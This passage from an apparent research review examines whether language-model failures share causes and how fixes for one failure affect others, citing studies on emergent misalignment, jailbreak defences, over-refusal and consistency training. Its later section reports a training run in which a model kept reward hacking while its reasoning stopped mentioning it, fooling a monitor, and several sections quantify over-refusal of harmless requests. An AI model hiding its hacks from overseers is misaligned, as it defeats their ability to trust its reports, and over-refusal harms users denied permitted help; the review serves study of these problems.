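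This is good evidence that the three kinds of training changed behaviour through some of the same heads. But the replacement test used only nine prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical copy. Using the same answers may have made the copies look more alike. The shared heads might also resemble those that Izawa and colleagues found, which help to produce any strong persona. And because all three datasets consist of harmful advice, the experiment covers one failure produced in three ways, and doesn't show whether the same heads contribute to sycophancy or invented facts.

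Giordani (2025) proposes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training instead of giving it a new character. In a Qwen model trained on such code, the hidden states resembled those of the safety-trained model in early layers but drifted back towards those of the pretrained model in later ones. Giordani also compared how post-training had changed the model's responses to insecure code and to toxic text. One of the main directions of change was very similar for both, so if training on insecure code weakens that change, it might also weaken the model's resistance to toxic text.

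Erosion of safety training would explain why Hunter and colleagues saw one model move towards its pretrained version whatever they trained it to do. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training. Giordani's evidence is also purely observational, with no steering to test whether the shared direction affects behaviour.

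Giordani compared the weight changes that training on insecure code would cause when the user wanted the code for teaching and when the user didn't. The changes often pointed in opposite directions, but Giordani had first subtracted the average over both groups. If the groups are the same size, this subtraction makes their averages exact opposites whenever they differ at all. The comparison therefore shows that the user's stated purpose matters, but not that the two kinds of training work against each other.

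### Two groups of failures in NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared four failures within one framework. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, and grouped the features into 270 "parcels" by which tasks activated them. They labeled each parcel, for example as "Country Identification" or "Legal-Moral Evaluation", and compared its activity in good and bad answers.

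Sun and colleagues place hallucination and social bias in one group, as failures to select or combine information correctly. They place sycophancy and failure to refuse harmful requests in a second group, as failures to control behaviour. In the second group, good and bad answers differed more in parcels related to control than in parcels related to representing information. But the researchers seem to have chosen the groups before checking them against the data, and they also decided which parcels belonged to each system. Grouping the failures by their patterns of activity alone would be a stronger test.

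Sun and colleagues' results suggest that hallucination is not a single failure. The Country Identification parcel was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA but more active in true answers on ordinary factual questions, by almost the same amount. They interpret the first pattern as the model recalling associations without checking them, and the second as the model failing to bring relevant facts together. This supports the argument in *HalluLens* that TruthfulQA measures something other than invented facts.

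Steering the parcels reduced the failures they were chosen for. In Gemma2-2B, for example, steering raised the share of harmful requests refused on one test from 38.3% to 98.6%. Sun and colleagues scored the hallucination intervention on factual accuracy and the refusal intervention on refusals, so neither result shows whether failures in the same group share a mechanism.

The grouping conflicts with the H-Neurons result, which links hallucination to sycophancy and harmful compliance. It agrees better with the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in which truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness of refusal. Steering the hallucination parcels and measuring bias and sycophancy in the same model could help decide between the grouping and the H-Neurons result. Bias should change more than sycophancy if Sun and colleagues are right, and less if hallucination is a form of over-compliance.

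## Experiments that reduce one failure and measure the others

If several failures share a cause, a developer who fixes one should see the others improve. This has happened in some experiments. Training on about 200 good examples removed most of the misconduct that insecure code had induced in GPT-4o, and inoculation prompting largely kept cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. But researchers had only just created these failures by training on a narrow set of data. The failures of released models come from many stages of training, and fixes for them have had mixed side effects.

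In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained small open models on general human preferences. The training improved the models' moral judgements but made them less truthful, more prone to stereotypes and more likely to leak private information. Because the training didn't target any of these failures, the study doesn't show what happens when a developer tries to fix a particular one.

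### CrossRiskEval

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tested this question on an unusually large scale. Their method, CrossRiskEval, takes "defended" models, which someone has altered to reduce one kind of risk, and compares them with the originals. It covers three kinds of risk, with three measures of each:

| Kind of risk | What the three measures count |
|---|---|
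| Safety | Toxic language; compliance with requests for illegal acts; refusal of harmless requests |
| Bias | Failure to recognise stereotypes; agreement with stereotypes; answers to questions that assume a stereotype |
| Privacy | Disagreement with people's judgements about privacy; answers to requests for private information; real email addresses revealed from training data |

Meng and colleagues made 18 of the 32 defended models themselves, by applying six methods (two for each kind of risk) to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The other 14 were models that the inventors of various methods had released. For each defended model, they measured the six risks outside the kind that the defence targeted and calculated

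relative change = (risk after the defence − risk before) / risk before

For example, one method of protecting privacy raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with requests for illegal acts from 37.1% to 50.2%, a relative change of 35.2%. The researchers ran every comparison five times with different random seeds to test whether the change was significant. They excluded 26 comparisons in which the risk started near zero, because relative changes are unreliable in such cases, leaving 166.

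The defence significantly changed another risk in 128 of the comparisons (77.1%), whereas chance alone would produce about eight such changes. The other risk got worse in 83 cases and better in 45. The split was nearly even in the 18 models that Meng and colleagues made (42 worse, 37 better), but most of the changes in the 14 released models were harmful (41 worse, 8 better). Loss of general ability doesn't explain the changes in the 18 models, because none of them lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

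The 77.1% figure is a poor measure of how serious the side effects were. Some statistically significant changes were tiny, such as a rise in one bias measure from 59.0% to 59.9%. The five runs also varied only the randomness in the models' answers, not the training, so they show that a particular defended model differs from its original, but not that applying the method again would have the same side effect.

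The balance of harm and help depended on which risk the defence targeted. The table covers the 18 models, and the last two rows follow from the paper's totals:

| Defence against | Effect on | Significantly worse | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Privacy violations | Bias | 5 | 6 |
| Bias | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Harmful output | Bias | 2 | 8 |
| Harmful output | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
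| Privacy violations | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Reducing bias usually made privacy worse, but protecting privacy had no consistent effect on bias. Methods with the same target also had different side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, one safety method reduced answers to requests for private information by 33.5%, while another more than tripled them. The same method could have opposite effects on different models. Preference training against harmful output increased disagreement with people's privacy judgements by 28.3% in Llama-3.2-1B but reduced it by 8.9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

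This is poor evidence for a general tendency to fail, because such a tendency would make most side effects helpful whatever the method. It also counts against completely separate causes, since fixes do affect other risks. Thomson's sampling model, with its many partly shared processes, fits better, but only with the added assumption that some shared processes reduce one risk while increasing another.

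The choice of test also affected whether a problem showed up. A Mistral model trained to forget harmful knowledge responded to direct requests for private information just as it had before the training. But when Meng and colleagues used prompts designed to extract email addresses from its training data, it revealed 60.1% more addresses than the original model did.

### Side effects that come from refusing more or less

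Four of the nine measures count refusals, all with the same automatic classifier. A defence that makes a model refuse more often will therefore change several scores at once. The model should comply with fewer illegal requests, refuse more harmless ones, and answer fewer questions about private information or stereotypes.

The published figures suggest that this happened often. Twelve of the 18 models had defences against bias or privacy violations. In all 12, compliance with illegal requests and refusal of harmless requests moved in opposite directions, although a few of the changes were too small to be significant. These defences seem to have changed how readily the models refused, without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Each such change produces one harmful side effect and one helpful one, which partly explains the even balance between the two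 in these models.

The released models show the other pattern. In all nine that had defences against bias or privacy violations, the two errors moved in the same direction. Both rose in eight of them, which suggests that the defences made those models worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. This is worse for users than a shift in caution, which would lower one error while raising the other.

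Refusal also makes the most encouraging row of the table, in which defences against harmful output reduced bias, harder to interpret. Six of the eight improvements were reductions of 17% to 61% in explicit agreement with stereotypes. Refusing to answer also lowers agreement, so these models may have become more cautious rather than less biased.

CrossRiskEval measures only effects between different kinds of risk. Because it classes over-refusal as a safety risk, its total leaves out the effect of safety defences on over-refusal, which is one of the best-known side effects.

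### Controls with harmless training

Fine-tuning itself could cause some of these changes, as with the drift that Hunter and colleagues found. To check, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence had made another risk worse and gave the original models a similar amount of training on school mathematics instead.

| Model and target of the defence | Risk that got worse | Change after the defence | Change after mathematics training |
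|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy | Compliance with illegal requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bias | Disagreement with people about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias | Disagreement with people about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, bias | Compliance with illegal requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In all four cases the defence did much more harm than the mathematics training, so fine-tuning in general doesn't fully explain the harm. In two of them, though, the mathematics training alone produced roughly a third of the increase. Meng and colleagues had also selected these cases because the harm was clear. We can't determine from the controls how many of the other 124 significant changes would also have occurred after harmless training.

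### Neurons with opposite effects on two risks

Meng and colleagues then examined the models' neurons in seven cases. For each risk, they ranked neurons by how strongly each one influenced the probability of a word that signals the risk, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. They took the neurons that ranked highly for both the targeted risk and the affected one, then raised and lowered each neuron's activity to see the effect.

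Every case had between 30 and 185 neurons that reduced one risk and increased the other, and usually a similar or larger number that pushed both risks in the same direction. In the privacy defence that made Llama-3.2-1B more compliant with illegal requests, for example, the two risks had 281 candidate neurons in common. Of these, 83 had opposite effects on the two risks, 133 had the same effect, and the rest were unclear. Two failures can therefore share many components even if fixing one doesn't fix the other. The effect on the other failure depends on which of the shared neurons the fix changes, and in which direction.

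To test whether these neurons contributed to the side effects, Meng and colleagues reset the ones with opposite effects to their original activity in five cases where a defence had caused harm. This reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase in the telltale word's probability. Resetting 200 random neurons from the same layers reversed less of it.

The practical application is to protect these neurons from the start. Meng and colleagues repeated the defence training with the weights of the 52 to 165 neurons frozen, so that training could change only the rest of the model. They define the share of harm offset as

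(risk after the ordinary defence − risk after the frozen one) / (risk after the ordinary defence − original risk)

| Model and target of the defence | Original risk | Ordinary defence | With neurons frozen | Harm offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, bias | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
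| Llama-3.1-8B, privacy | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, bias | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

A figure above 100% means that the risk ended up lower than before any defence. All five defences still met their original targets, so the result is promising and shows that at least some side effects are avoidable. The percentages make the effect look slightly larger than it is, because 100% represents a change of less than one percentage point. Freezing the same number of random neurons would help to show whether the choice of neurons matters. Measuring the other risks would also be useful, because if a defence can't work through the frozen neurons, it may work through others that have their own side effects.

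### How far the results apply to frontier models

The models in CrossRiskEval have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and several of the released ones are adaptations of Llama 2 and other models from 2023. CrossRiskEval's exact figures almost certainly don't apply to frontier models, because the sign of a side effect could change even between two small Llama models.

Developers also train frontier models differently. Each defence in CrossRiskEval targeted a single risk, and Meng and colleagues chose which version of their own models to keep based only on that risk. A large developer trains against many failures together and tests for them before release, so it would probably notice if a privacy fix increased harmful compliance by a third, and it could then add training data to correct the problem. For frontier models, side effects are more worrying when they affect behaviours that the developer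 doesn't measure or measures badly.

The existence of side effects probably carries over, because experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have also found them. But CrossRiskEval does not directly measure hallucination, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning or reward hacking. The evidence on those failures comes from separate, mostly narrower studies.

### Reducing hallucination can weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) examined two existing methods that make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity. Both improved Llama-3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. A third method, which the researchers built themselves, had the same side effect, and stronger versions weakened refusal more.

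They trace the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. Suppressing these heads to reduce false answers also weakens refusal. Their proposed remedy, which resembles freezing neurons, identifies the features involved in refusal and prevents fine-tuning from altering them.

The over-compliance hypothesis predicts the opposite, and suppressing H-Neurons did generally reduce both acceptance of false premises and harmful compliance. The results may conflict because the two interventions act on different parts of the model, or because TruthfulQA is a poor test of invented facts. The TruthfulQA result does fit the negative correlation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between TruthfulQA and one test of refusal.

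Part of the effect could arise because refusal is fragile. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. If it is fragile, many strong interventions would damage it, whether or not they had anything to do with truth. Comparing the truthfulness methods with equally large changes unrelated to truthfulness would help show whether the effect is specific to truthfulness.

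### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

The trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal is much better established. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, applied seven existing defences against jailbreaks to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That makes 21 combinations of defence and model. In 19 of them the defence reduced the success of jailbreaks, and in 18 of those 19 over-refusal increased. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

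| Defence | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| Unlearning harmful answers (NPO) | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 5.2% | 55.9% |
| Disrupting harmful internal states (CB) | 7.5% | 45.2% |
| The new method | 8.6% | 25.4% |

The strongest defence in the table made the model refuse nine out of ten of the harmless requests. These requests come from benchmarks and were designed to look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Across the seven existing defences on this model, the two error rates have a correlation of −0.87, calculated from the published averages. Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation across released models, which is consistent with this because those models also differ in how well they recognise harmful requests. Most of these defences don't seem to improve that ability.

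To explain the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones using the model's hidden states. They then applied it to harmless requests that the model tends to refuse, and it classified most of them as harmful. Training a model to refuse everything in the harmful region of its hidden states therefore makes it refuse these harmless requests too.

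Their own method gives less weight to harmful examples that closely resemble wrongly refused ones. It also trains the model to refuse after seeing the beginning of a harmful answer, which gives it more context than the request alone. On Llama-3-8B the method reduced both errors, although one of the three over-refusal tests showed no improvement. This shows that reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other, as the *OPIUM* experiment on Qwen2.5-7B also suggested. On Mistral-7B, however, the method cut successful jailbreaks from 46.1% to 12.2% but raised over-refusal from 13.5% to 21.0%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it changed very little.

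Trying to reduce over-refusal carries the opposite risk, that a model's safety protections will weaken. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) identified the words that triggered refusals of harmless prompts and told models to ignore them, among other techniques. The models answered more harmless prompts. The paper is less clear about the effect on safety, as its abstract describes the protections as robust while its introduction warns that they may weaken.

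### Consistency training

Some training methods reduce more than one failure. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as two cases of the same problem. A model answers a plain question correctly, or refuses a plain harmful request, but behaves differently when the prompt also contains a user's opinion or a jailbreak. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to this "wrapped" prompt as it would to the plain one.

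There are two versions. The first, which Chua and colleagues introduced to reduce biases such as sycophancy, works on the model's outputs. It records the model's answer to the plain prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. The second works on hidden states. It adjusts the model to reduce

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h(wrapped) is the hidden state that the model being trained computes for the wrapped prompt, and h₀(plain) is the hidden state that the original model computes for the plain prompt. The average covers all layers and the text that the two prompts share at the end.

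Irpan and colleagues first checked that hidden states matter by copying them from the plain prompt into the wrapped one. This raised the share of non-sycophantic answers in Gemma 2 2B from 49% to 86%. Training on the loss raised it to 64%.

The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in models up to the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The output version didn't reduce accuracy on MMLU, and slightly increased it in two models with 27 billion parameters. At least for factual questions with a suggested wrong answer, a developer can reduce sycophancy without an obvious drawback.

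Jailbreaks were harder. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests of each kind:

| Training against jailbreaks | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the jailbreak tests, output training cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests, though some milder settings increased these refusals less. The trade-off therefore exists in a model much closer to the frontier than those in CrossRiskEval. Irpan and colleagues expect that the standard practice of adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data would fix this. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

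Irpan and colleagues reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks with one method, but they trained against each separately, with its own data, so the result doesn't show that the two have a common cause. A more informative experiment would be to train a model only against sycophancy and then try to jailbreak it. If it resisted better than before, without refusing more harmless requests, that would be good evidence of a shared weakness. The results also suggest some caution, since one version of the method, matching hidden states, worked as well as the other, output training, against sycophancy but much worse against jailbreaks. That may be partly for a technical reason, because some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt and leave little shared text to train on.

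### Training for warmth

Changing a model's manner can also worsen several failures at once. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models to be warmer increased both errors and sycophancy. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives useful detail about the causes.

In one study, models ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o were fine-tuned on 1,617 real chatbot conversations, with the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer while keeping their content. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, lower than the headline range of 10 to 30.

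Warm models made about 7 more errors per 100 questions than the original models, and 11 more when the user stated a false belief. Most of the increase therefore occurs even when the user gives no opinion to agree with. The gap grew similarly when the user expressed sadness, from 6.8 to 11.9 percentage points.

The best evidence that warmth causes the extra errors comes from a control with the opposite style. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations to be cold and direct, and trained two of the models on them. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. So neither fine-tuning itself nor the topics of the conversations can explain the warm models' extra errors. Shorter answers don't explain them either, since adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system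 prompt, without any training, also increased errors, but less consistently.

It is less clear whether warmth training weakens refusal. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused direct harmful requests at similar rates. But Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak. Both could be right, because a model may refuse a direct request but comply with a jailbreak. The Mistral model in CrossRiskEval similarly passed the direct privacy test but failed the extraction test. If both findings hold, warmth training increases factual errors, sycophancy and harmful compliance, the three failures that over-compliance is supposed to explain.

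Cheung and Yang suspect that the problem lies partly in the training data. Their alternative data pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, and they report better results with it on four models. A model trained to be kind to hostile users without giving in to them may learn to separate warmth from compliance. As with inoculation prompting, how a trait spreads depends on the context in which the model learns it.

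### A fix that hides the failure

A fix can also appear to work because it changes what the developer sees. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

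During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have mistakenly thought that the penalty was working.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer words. Although cheating had increased, a monitor that looked for any mention would have shown a slight improvement, and one that counted keywords would have shown a large one.

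In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. The penalty may not have caused the increase in cheating, which often grows during reinforcement learning anyway. One small run is limited evidence, but it shows how a fix for reward hacking can produce unfaithful reasoning. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

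This case suggests that, in the other experiments, a fix may reduce two failures together because the model has become better at avoiding what both tests detect. Checking the behaviour itself, as Google did by examining the solutions, is safer than relying on the model's account of it.

### Fixes and their side effects

| Fix or change | Target | Side effect measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
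| Bias defences (Meng and colleagues) | Stereotyping | Privacy risks | Worse in 14 of 16 significant changes |
| Safety defences (Meng and colleagues) | Harmful output | Stereotyping | Better in 8 of 10 significant changes, perhaps through more refusals |
| Truthfulness methods (Mahmoud and colleagues) | False answers | Harmful compliance | Worse |
| Seven jailbreak defences (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Worse in 18 of the 19 cases where the defence worked |
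| New method on Llama-3-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Better |
| Output consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | Sycophancy | General knowledge | Unchanged or slightly better |
| Output consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Worse |
| Warmth training (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Unfriendly manner | Factual errors and sycophancy | Worse |
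| Warmth training (Cheung and Yang) | Unfriendly manner | Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse |
| Penalty on written reasoning (Dragan and Popa) | Reward hacking | Hacking that the reasoning doesn't mention | Worse |
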